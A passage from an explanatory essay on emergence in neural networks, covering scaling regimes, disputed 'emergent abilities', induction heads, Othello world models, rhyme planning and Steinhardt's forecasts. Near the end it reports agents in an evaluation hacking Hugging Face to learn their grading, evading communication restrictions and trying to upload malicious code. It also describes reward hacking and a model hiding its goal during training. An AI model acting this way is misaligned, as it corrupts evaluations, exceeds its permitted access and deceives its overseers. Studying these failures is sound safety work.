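f(x) = c × [a₁r(w₁x) + a₂r(w₂x) + … + a_N r(w_N x)]

Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight w, applies the bending step r, and multiplies the result by a second weight a. The factor c keeps the output from growing too large as N increases. Theorists usually set c to 1/√N or 1/N.

### Two infinite networks

Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons and training has to raise its output by 1. If c is 1/√N, or 1/100, the sum in brackets must rise by 100, which is 0.01 per neuron. With a million neurons, the rise is 0.001 per neuron. If c is 1/N, the sum must rise by 10,000, which is 1 per neuron, the same as in a network of a million.

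With 1/√N scaling, an infinitely wide network can learn even though each neuron barely changes. This is called the "lazy" regime, in which the network's output changes in proportion to the changes in its weights.

A training step on one example, x′, therefore changes the output f(x) at any other input, x, by the product of the step size, the error at x′, and a number K(x, x′). K is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's effect on f(x) times its effect on f(x′). Theorists call K the neural tangent kernel.

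In a finite network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. With infinitely many neurons, the randomness averages out, and because the weights hardly move, K stays fixed.

For example, suppose every weight starts at 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the infinite network, K(1, 1) is 1, K(2, 1) is 2 and K(−1, 1) is 0. A training step that raises the output at x = 1 by 0.1 also raises it by 0.2 at x = 2 and leaves it unchanged at x = −1. These values of K stay the same throughout training, whatever the network is learning.

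Training has become kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts the answer for a new input from the training examples, using a fixed measure of their similarity to it. So here "more" makes the system simpler. Nothing that happens inside the network affects the outcome, and the network still detects the same features it randomly started with. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives this result and comments, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning."

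With 1/N scaling, features do change. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls this the feature-learning regime, or the mean-field limit. Theorists track the distribution of the neurons' weights instead of individual neurons. Each neuron responds to the network's error, which depends on the average contribution of all the neurons. Similarly, each spin in Weiss's approximation responds to the average of its neighbours.

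Both networks have infinitely many neurons and learn by gradient descent, but only one is equivalent to an older method. The behaviour of a very large network therefore depends on how it was made large. Iron doesn't raise this problem, because adding more iron to a block doesn't change the forces between neighbouring atoms.

The contrast needs qualification. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) narrows the claim that lazy networks learn no features, noting that in a well-known comparison the claim applied to networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. Plain 1/N scaling also breaks down in networks with many layers, where signals can fade to nothing. According to *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025), a more careful scheme called µP keeps features changing. It also lets developers find good settings, such as the step size, on a small network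 and reuse them on a large one, because engineers chose the scaling to make this few-to-many step work.

### What happened as language models grew

When companies build larger models, they usually increase the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computation together, so no single number corresponds to N.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They measured scale mainly by computation. They traced the idea of emergence to "More Is Different" and compared the change to a phase transition. Performance stays close to random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above it. They added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, so their definition combines two senses of emergence, sharpness and surprise.

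The best-known example is adding three-digit numbers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, reported these results for models in the GPT-3 family:

| Weights | Three-digit sums answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 billion | Less than 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

These figures are old, and the largest model has 13 times as many weights as the one before it. The table doesn't show whether a model halfway between them in size would have scored 15 percent or 60.

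Another case did surprise the people who built the models. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance once it reached 540 billion weights.

The thresholds vary between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models rose above chance at 13 billion weights and Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion. One technique in Wei and colleagues' list, writing out the intermediate steps of long sums, begins to help at only 40 million weights. They warned that an ability's threshold is not fixed, because better training text, for instance, might lower it.

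### The objection about scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of getting each token of a five-token answer right. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the model scores p⁵ on average. If it loses a point for each wrong token, it loses 5 × (1 − p) points on average.

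| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

From 30 to 90 percent, the number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one in each row, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned to add.

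Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 49 to 51 percent, the model's mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Short tests add to the illusion. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every GPT-3 model they tried did better than chance at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance on both tasks also improved smoothly with size when they scored answers by the number of wrong tokens.

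They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the reported cases. Over 92 percent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of marking, exact match and multiple choice. They also created a jump on purpose, using networks that compress photographs and reconstruct them. The error in the reconstructions falls smoothly as these networks grow, but when only those with an error below a chosen threshold counted as successes, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

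The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. They also wrote that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was improving in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. They wrote that this improvement neither explains why accuracy rises sharply nor predicts the size at which it will.

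### Jumps that survive a smoother score

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute the choice of a smoother score. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. The size of that error is a good reason to care about exact answers, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happens inside the model.

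Their objection to the BIG-Bench analysis is stronger. One part of that analysis counted a case as emergent only if the total improvement was more than 100 times the typical improvement from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would have a ratio of 8.5, far below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Jumps that remain under a smooth score are better evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. On two large multiple-choice exams, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. This bend is less dramatic than a jump, but it appeared in the accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer, so the marking scheme didn't produce it.

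Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found an explanation that neither side had proposed. Developers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

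At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that mostly succeeded and those that mostly failed. The share that mostly succeeded rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily get one that mostly failed at one size and one that mostly succeeded at the next, and would then see a sudden jump in performance.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the loss. They also appeared in a language model with 500 million weights. The researchers scrambled its last layers in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time. Answering in this format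 is a modest ability, and retraining a damaged model isn't the same as training a new one, but the split was also clear in the loss.

A test can tell a success from a failure, but it can't tell apart two orderings of the same neurons. Success and failure still don't correspond to the two states of a magnet, because no symmetry turns a success into a failure.

Some of the changes in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No model with fewer than three layers could do the longer sums, but some models with three layers could. The ability therefore required a minimum size, but that size was tiny and well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

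Berti and colleagues describe another abrupt change, reported in a 2025 study by Xinran Gu and co-authors, who trained models on invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Memorisation also changed abruptly at a critical model size. Both transitions were visible in the loss.

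Sun and Wang, whose 2025 work the same survey covers, compared thousands of openly available models on twelve benchmarks and instead found gradual, sometimes wavy curves with no sharp transitions. This can still fit the other findings, because if abilities appear at 13 billion weights in one family and 68 billion in another, a curve that averages over many families will be smooth even if each family improves abruptly.

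By 2026, researchers had good evidence against both simple positions. The marking scheme explains many of the reported jumps, but some transitions remain abrupt under every smooth score that researchers have tried on them. And when one run jumps at a particular size, other runs of the same design may not jump at that size.

Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether it can be predicted, and forecasters have made some progress on prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates in small models and extrapolate from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that another group fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and used the size of this shift to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained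 with up to four times as much computation. That is a small increase compared with the step from one generation of models to the next.

### Transitions inside transformers

The best-documented sudden change in a transformer happens during training, not as models get larger. Given the sequence A B C A B, a trained model predicts C using an induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that finds the earlier A B and copies what came next. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic saw these heads form in a narrow period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During that period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The training loss also showed a small bump, and because loss is a continuous measure, the change doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

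The researchers also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. An induction head depends on another head, normally in a different layer, that links each token to the one before it. When the researchers built that link into the design, models with one layer gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. An extra layer can therefore give a network a new method. But this change is unlike the magnet because it requires only two layers rather than billions of weights.

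Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a phase transition in a much smaller system. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five random seeds. At regular intervals during training, they had the model generate 30,000 characters. They split this output into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

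About 40 percent of the way through training, several measurements changed together. The average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The number of different wrong words peaked and then fell. "You" replaced fragments such as "y" and "yo".

Hong and Hong mainly measured how evenly the correct words were spread. They split the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. Rare, random events give a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio means more regular spacing. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the ratio for wrong words did the reverse. They interpreted this flip as a reorganisation of the model.

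A much simpler process would produce the same flip, with no hidden order among the words. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q for correct words and q for wrong ones. As q gradually rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This process wouldn't by itself explain the peak in wrong words or a brief reversal that Hong and Hong saw in the middle of the change.

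Their transition also doesn't appear in the loss, the most direct smooth score, which fell steadily throughout, as they point out themselves. They reply to Schaeffer and colleagues that their own measurements are continuous, but all of these start by sorting words into correct and incorrect. A three-letter word counts as correct only if all three letters are right, so p³ creates the same problem as p⁵.

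Hong and Hong also trained only one size of model. The standard check in physics is whether the change gets steeper as the system grows, as the magnetization curve does when N increases, and they leave that for future work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that talk of phase transitions in networks is only qualitative until someone specifies an order parameter and how the system grows.

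### Sharpness and novelty

Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that understanding them takes new concepts. His conclusion doesn't require the properties to appear suddenly, because a property can be new even if it develops gradually.

McKenzie gives examples from physics in which the sharpness of a change doesn't indicate whether it produces something new in kind. When water boils, its density jumps, but a liquid and a gas differ only in degree, and at high enough pressure one can turn the liquid into the gas without any jump. By contrast, the new properties of glasses develop smoothly as the material cools.

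The same distinction applies to language models. A rise from 8 to 80 percent accuracy on three-digit sums is steep, but it can be described with a concept we already had, getting sums right. "Induction head" is a new concept that lets a researcher predict how a model will continue a repeated sequence without reading its weights. The concept would be just as useful if the heads had formed slowly.

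Whether a curve is smooth or steep is therefore weak evidence about whether Anderson's argument applies to networks. Berti and colleagues, who reach a similar view, propose testing whether a description with far fewer variables than the weights can explain an ability, and whether changing the mechanism it identifies changes the model's behaviour. Nobody has yet tried this test on most of the 137 emergent abilities in the catalogue that came out of Wei and colleagues' work.

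## Does it matter that a network's abilities come from its training data?

Nobody has to teach iron to be magnetic. Its atoms all follow the same simple rules, and the magnetism comes from their interactions. A language model learns French from text that French speakers wrote, and training adjusts each of its billions of weights separately. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, base the main objection from complexity science on this difference. (Complexity science studies systems with many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, brains and economies.)

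### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues describe emergence in physics and chemistry as "knowledge-out", because many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex order. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed, trained or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from the system's inputs or environment, and learning or evolution builds it into the parts one by one. When a network does well at something its developers trained it to do, people usually just say that it learned.

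On this view, a new ability isn't emergent merely because it is surprising or sudden. A program may fail until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but that jump only shows that the program is finished. Surprise is also hard to judge, because nobody knows how much information about the world human language already contains. In the extreme case, a network could match every detail of its data without simplifying anything.

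Krakauer and colleagues instead look for coarse-graining inside the network. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and a few other quantities. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once the engineer knows them, details about individual molecules no longer improve the prediction. The equivalent in a network would be a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to the weights.Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

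1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces a new organisation with a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
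5. **Generalization:** abilities that arose from one task can solve different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues accept one neural network as a clear case of emergence, from work by Guth and Ménard. As some networks grow, their error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the weights changed in kind at the peak of the error. Krakauer and colleagues count this as emergence because the change was inside the network and came with better performance.

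### Brains and DNA

The distinction can't by itself show that networks lack emergence, because Krakauer and colleagues also class brains, organisms and economies as knowledge-in systems. Their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and memory networks like Hopfield's. They do write that we would hardly call a property emergent if training "programmed" it, but they accept flocking even though natural selection shaped the behaviour of birds in much the same way. The objection works better as a standard of evidence. To show emergence, researchers have to look inside the network, because good performance is not enough.

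Anderson's account also covers such systems. He thought the next stage after crystals was a structure that is regular enough to be "read out" but whose elements vary from place to place. His examples were DNA, a line of type and a movie film. A salt crystal repeats the same unit, whereas each position along a strand of DNA can hold any of four bases. Chemistry allows an enormous number of sequences, so the one in a particular animal depends on its ancestry. Similarly, the properties of metal don't determine which letters a printer puts in a line of type.

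Anderson called this "information-bearing crystallinity" and thought it seemed essential to life. He also mentioned order in time, giving spoken language and computers as examples. This part of his article was speculative, and he didn't explain the mechanism in as much detail as he did for magnets. But his hierarchy clearly includes structures whose content comes from outside.

McKenzie likewise doesn't require an emergent property to have a particular origin. One of his examples of emergence is literature, because the idea of a romantic novel is meaningless at the level of the alphabet. He adds in a footnote that the comparison with physics is imperfect, because an author creates a novel while a crystal forms spontaneously.

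A structure's origin matters to Anderson's argument only if it affects how hard the structure is to derive from low-level rules. Suppose a random number generator, by luck, produced the exact weights of a trained chatbot. The two networks would behave identically, and their behaviour would be equally hard to work out from the weights.

The source of a network's abilities matters to anyone trying to predict them from the network's design and training rule. Neither includes the data, so nobody could even work out from them which language the model writes in.

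Someone who knows a network's training data can use it to predict what the network is likely to do, as McCoy and colleagues did when they predicted errors on rare ciphers. Physicists studying a magnet have no such shortcut. But the shortcut doesn't show whether the network has the internal variables that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

### A game board inside a network

To look for such variables, researchers first train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property from the network's activity (the numbers that pass between its layers). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it, so they then change the activity and check whether the output changes to match.

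Suppose a network's activity at some layer is (2, −1), and a positive second number means "this square holds my piece". Adding (0, 3) gives (2, 2), which changes only the record of that square. If the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, it is using the record.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares. They did not give it the rules or show it a board.

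The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent of the time after. To test for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

Their best probe misread 1.7 percent of the squares, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network, but it needed a nonlinear step to do so. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe read 99.6 percent of the squares correctly if it labeled them "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

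Both groups then changed the record of one square and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The table gives the average number of mistakes per position. The baseline is the average for the network's original predictions when compared with the altered board.

| Study | Change to the internal board | Baseline mistakes | Mistakes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
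| Li and colleagues | One square, in positions a legal game can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | One square, in positions no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Switch a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible positions are especially good evidence, because the network can't have seen them in training.

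Krakauer and colleagues cite the Othello work as a possible case of emergence through compression, but they call the evidence that the internal board causes the predictions "weak". These results make that judgment hard to accept. Nanda and colleagues' findings give a better reason for caution. From about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board, so it must have another way to find them. Yet changing the internal board late in the game still changes the predictions to match, with an average of 0.11 mistakes.

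Krakauer and colleagues also mention a claim that the network's internal model is only a large "bag of heuristics". For example, if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its mistakes. It also applies only to those four squares, so the network needs other rules for the rest of the board, whereas a person can state one rule for capturing discs that covers the whole board.

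This weakens the claim that the network has found a compact theory of Othello. But the board is still a useful higher-level variable, because someone can use it to predict legal moves without knowing how the network computes it. The pressure of a gas is useful in the same way, although it results from countless separate collisions. In the Othello network, 64 squares, each with three possible states, replace 512 numbers.

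More recently, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained several language models on Othello and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board's layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on more than one version of the game. Changing the last layer's activity to fit another version worked well early in a game but less well later on, because the preceding layers had already done much of the calculation for the original version.

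### Planning a rhyme

Researchers knew to look for a board in the Othello network, but they often don't know which variables to look for in a chatbot. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only some of the time and often corresponds to a concept people can name.

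Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. The model also changed the earlier words in the line to suit the new ending.

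The planned word is therefore a variable that affects the whole line. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the rhyme changed it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind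 of planning is universal in language models, even those with a billion weights.

Ma and Rui (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the lines switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so those models had the information at the line break but didn't use it there.

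Those two models instead kept going back to the last word of the first line while writing the second. Maar and colleagues often intervened on that word, so in many models they may have changed the word the second line had to rhyme with rather than a plan for how to end it.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, which requires the same internal representation to cause both the later word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition when they write "an" because "accountant" is coming. In couplets, models often identify the rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

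### Counting the characters in a line

Some of the most detailed evidence concerns Alexander's example, the more modest ability to predict where a line of text will break. The model has to count the characters since the last break, work out how wide the lines are and check whether the next word will fit, all from tokens, which don't show how long a word is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on text with lines of 15 to 150 characters. The model was predicting the breaks correctly by the third line.

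Researchers found the twisting curve that Alexander described by averaging the model's activity for each character count from 1 to 150. Its six dimensions account for 95 percent of the variation among the averages. A straight line would be less useful, because its points would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range of values. Several attention heads compare the curve for the count with a similar one for the line width, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. Together, they estimate how many characters remain.

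Gurnee and colleagues then changed the count in a prompt where the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. When they replaced the activity for 42 with the average for other counts, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break, so the intervention affected the count specifically and didn't damage the model's predictions in general.

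*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) qualifies this. Removing a similar curve made little difference to line breaks at the usual widths but increased the errors on wider lines. In the same paper, training a model directly on line breaks left an average error of 4.6 characters. Training it to arrange its counts along an ideal spiral made its activity fit the spiral better but left an average error of 7.3, so a tidy internal curve does not guarantee greater skill.

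In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that little was known about whether language models contain such structures. Anthropic published the line-break results the following month. They are good evidence for compression and novel bases, the third and fourth conditions, because the model makes its predictions using a few dimensions instead of a long list of separate counts. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis is time-consuming for researchers and is harder for concepts that can't be measured on a scale. Finding a variable for one ability is also little evidence that researchers will find one for another.

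### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues separately claim that even an emergent capability is not intelligence. They sum up intelligence as "less is more", meaning solving many problems quickly with a few ideas and little energy. For example, physicists use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric forces and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician, they write, is not "just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". They see little reason to expect intelligence from language models, because developers have trained these models for capability, using enormous numbers of weights.

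Krakauer and colleagues also cite research on monkeys and people who learned associations between symbols. Both developed a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, through trial and error. A spoken explanation could produce the same pattern in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown instruction having this kind of effect in a language model. Chatbots follow new instructions without any change to their weights, but that doesn't show their internal activity reorganises in the same way.

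The best evidence against comparing a model to a collection of calculators is that models reuse their internal mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in ordinary sums, in a table of astronomical observations and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

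The model also used many of the same features in English, French and Chinese to find the opposite of "small". When the researchers replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, it gave a synonym in all three languages. This is close to the modification and reuse of ideas that Krakauer and colleagues associate with intelligence.

Other findings from the same research support the view of Krakauer and colleagues. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, it could not describe this method accurately and said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Krakauer and colleagues also quote Anthropic's researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, which is the opposite of "less is more".

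Another reply, *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), questions whether human intelligence is as economical as they suggest. It grants that their view fits our everyday sense that getting many answers right is different from grasping a few deep ideas. But its subtitle describes artificial general intelligence as "an Archipelago of Experts", which suggests many separate skills instead of a few unifying ideas. Human experts also depend on large stocks of specialised knowledge. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a chess master remembered positions from real games far better than a beginner did, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. If chess mastery is a form of intelligence, then relying on many specialised patterns doesn't rule out intelligence in a machine.

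## What follows about how capable or dangerous AI could become?

Some people use the word "just" to argue about safety as well as ability. Written out, the argument is:

1. AI is just autocomplete.
2. Nothing that is just autocomplete could do the things that would make it dangerous, such as carry out a long plan or break into a computer network.
3. Therefore AI can't become dangerous.

Like the dismissals of AI's abilities, premise 2 relies on the constructionist hypothesis. Without that hypothesis, a critic needs a proof or an experiment to support the premise. Even if premise 2 were true, the argument would have a gap, because a system can do harm through lack of skill. For example, a chatbot that is bad at medicine could recommend ten times the right dose of a drug.

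Dropping premise 2 removes a reason to think AI is safe without giving a reason to think it is dangerous. "It's just atoms, so it can't explode" is a bad argument about both uranium and granite, even though granite doesn't explode. To tell them apart, a physicist has to study what the atoms do. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Suppose 1,000 nuclei split, and each split causes k more on average. If k is 0.9, the reaction dies out within 100 rounds. If k is 1.1, the hundredth round has about 14 million splits. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface, so k rises as the lump gets bigger.

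### Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI"

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, uses "emergence" in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI* to mean a change in kind that comes from a change in quantity, whether or not it is sudden. His first example is uranium. Another is traffic, since 10,000 cars might cross a stretch of highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 at once could take over an hour.

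In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he lists four such changes in the history of AI:

| Approximate date | What increased | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Data storage | Programs that learn from data became practical. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. |
| 2015 | Computing power and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods, for instance in translation. |
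| 2020 | Model size and training text | GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it to do so. |
| 2021 | Training time | Researchers discovered "grokking". |

In the grokking experiments, researchers trained small networks on made-up problems in logic and mathematics. After 1,000 training steps, the networks got every training example right but nearly every new one wrong. At around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new examples suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was almost perfect.

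Most machine learning researchers predict the future by extending trends. Steinhardt argues that this method undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He admits that his list of examples probably reflects selection and a bias towards recent events, and four hand-picked cases are indeed weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent.

At least one of his examples was predictable. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a large enough lump of uranium-235 would explode, before anyone had enough of it to try. They badly underestimated the amount needed, putting it at about 600 grams when a bare sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms. But people with the right concept, in this case the chain reaction, can foresee a change in kind.

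Steinhardt concludes that safety researchers should use thought experiments as well as comparisons with current systems and with humans. They should also expect failures that no existing system shows, some of which could appear too quickly for anyone to wait and see. His main example, in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), is a model with a goal its developers didn't intend. It behaves well during training so that training won't change the goal, then misbehaves once it is in use. But he disagrees with those who rely mostly on philosophy, because he thinks well-chosen experiments on today's systems can reveal a lot about future ones.

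A reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for abrupt changes came from experiments, and none of it showed that philosophical reasoning predicted them any better. Steinhardt replied that he didn't consider either approach superior. He thought the field relied on about 95 percent data and 5 percent philosophy, and he recommended a split closer to half and half. His reply answers the charge that he favoured philosophy, but it doesn't show that philosophy has made successful predictions.

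### How his expectations have fared

Steinhardt was right that future systems would differ in kind. GPT-3 got a fifth of three-digit sums wrong, but in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. It is less clear that quantity caused the change, because developers also changed how they train models, most importantly by adding reinforcement learning.

He was also right to expect strange failures. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) got internet access during an evaluation. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Some other agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository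 and tried to upload malicious code.

No language model of 2022 could have done this, but researchers already knew about the underlying problem, reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Steinhardt's post cites a 2021 study of it. The incidents therefore support both his prediction of new failures and his view that findings from small experiments carry over. They are weaker evidence for his thought experiment, since breaking rules to get a better grade is different from hiding a goal until training ends.

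His central prediction, "more qualitative changes", was also easy to satisfy. It rules out a future in which models only get steadily better at what they already do, but leaves open which abilities will appear and when.

### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a harsher version of this complaint 15 years earlier, in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argued that everything larger than a quark arises from the interactions of smaller things, so calling a market crash "emergent" tells us only that it isn't a quark. He had often heard people say that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it, but accepting the statement doesn't help anyone make new predictions about how minds behave. He suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence conveys any less.

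He objects only to the noun "emergence" and accepts "X emerges from Y" if Y is a specific model with working parts, as when chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

When a commenter offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky replied that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too. A critic in a later discussion, *Is Emergence Magic?*, cites this exchange as a sign that Yudkowsky attacked confused versions of the idea instead of those its leading proponents hold. The criticism has some merit, because Anderson offered a specific mechanism, broken symmetry, which physicists can use to calculate how a magnet's order parameter changes with temperature.

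Yudkowsky's test separates useful claims about AI from empty ones. A developer can't use the claim that "reasoning emerges at scale" to predict what the next model will do. An example of a useful claim is that copying a repeated sequence depends on an induction head, which normally needs two layers. A developer can make predictions from this claim, and an experiment could show it to be wrong.

### The argument cuts both ways

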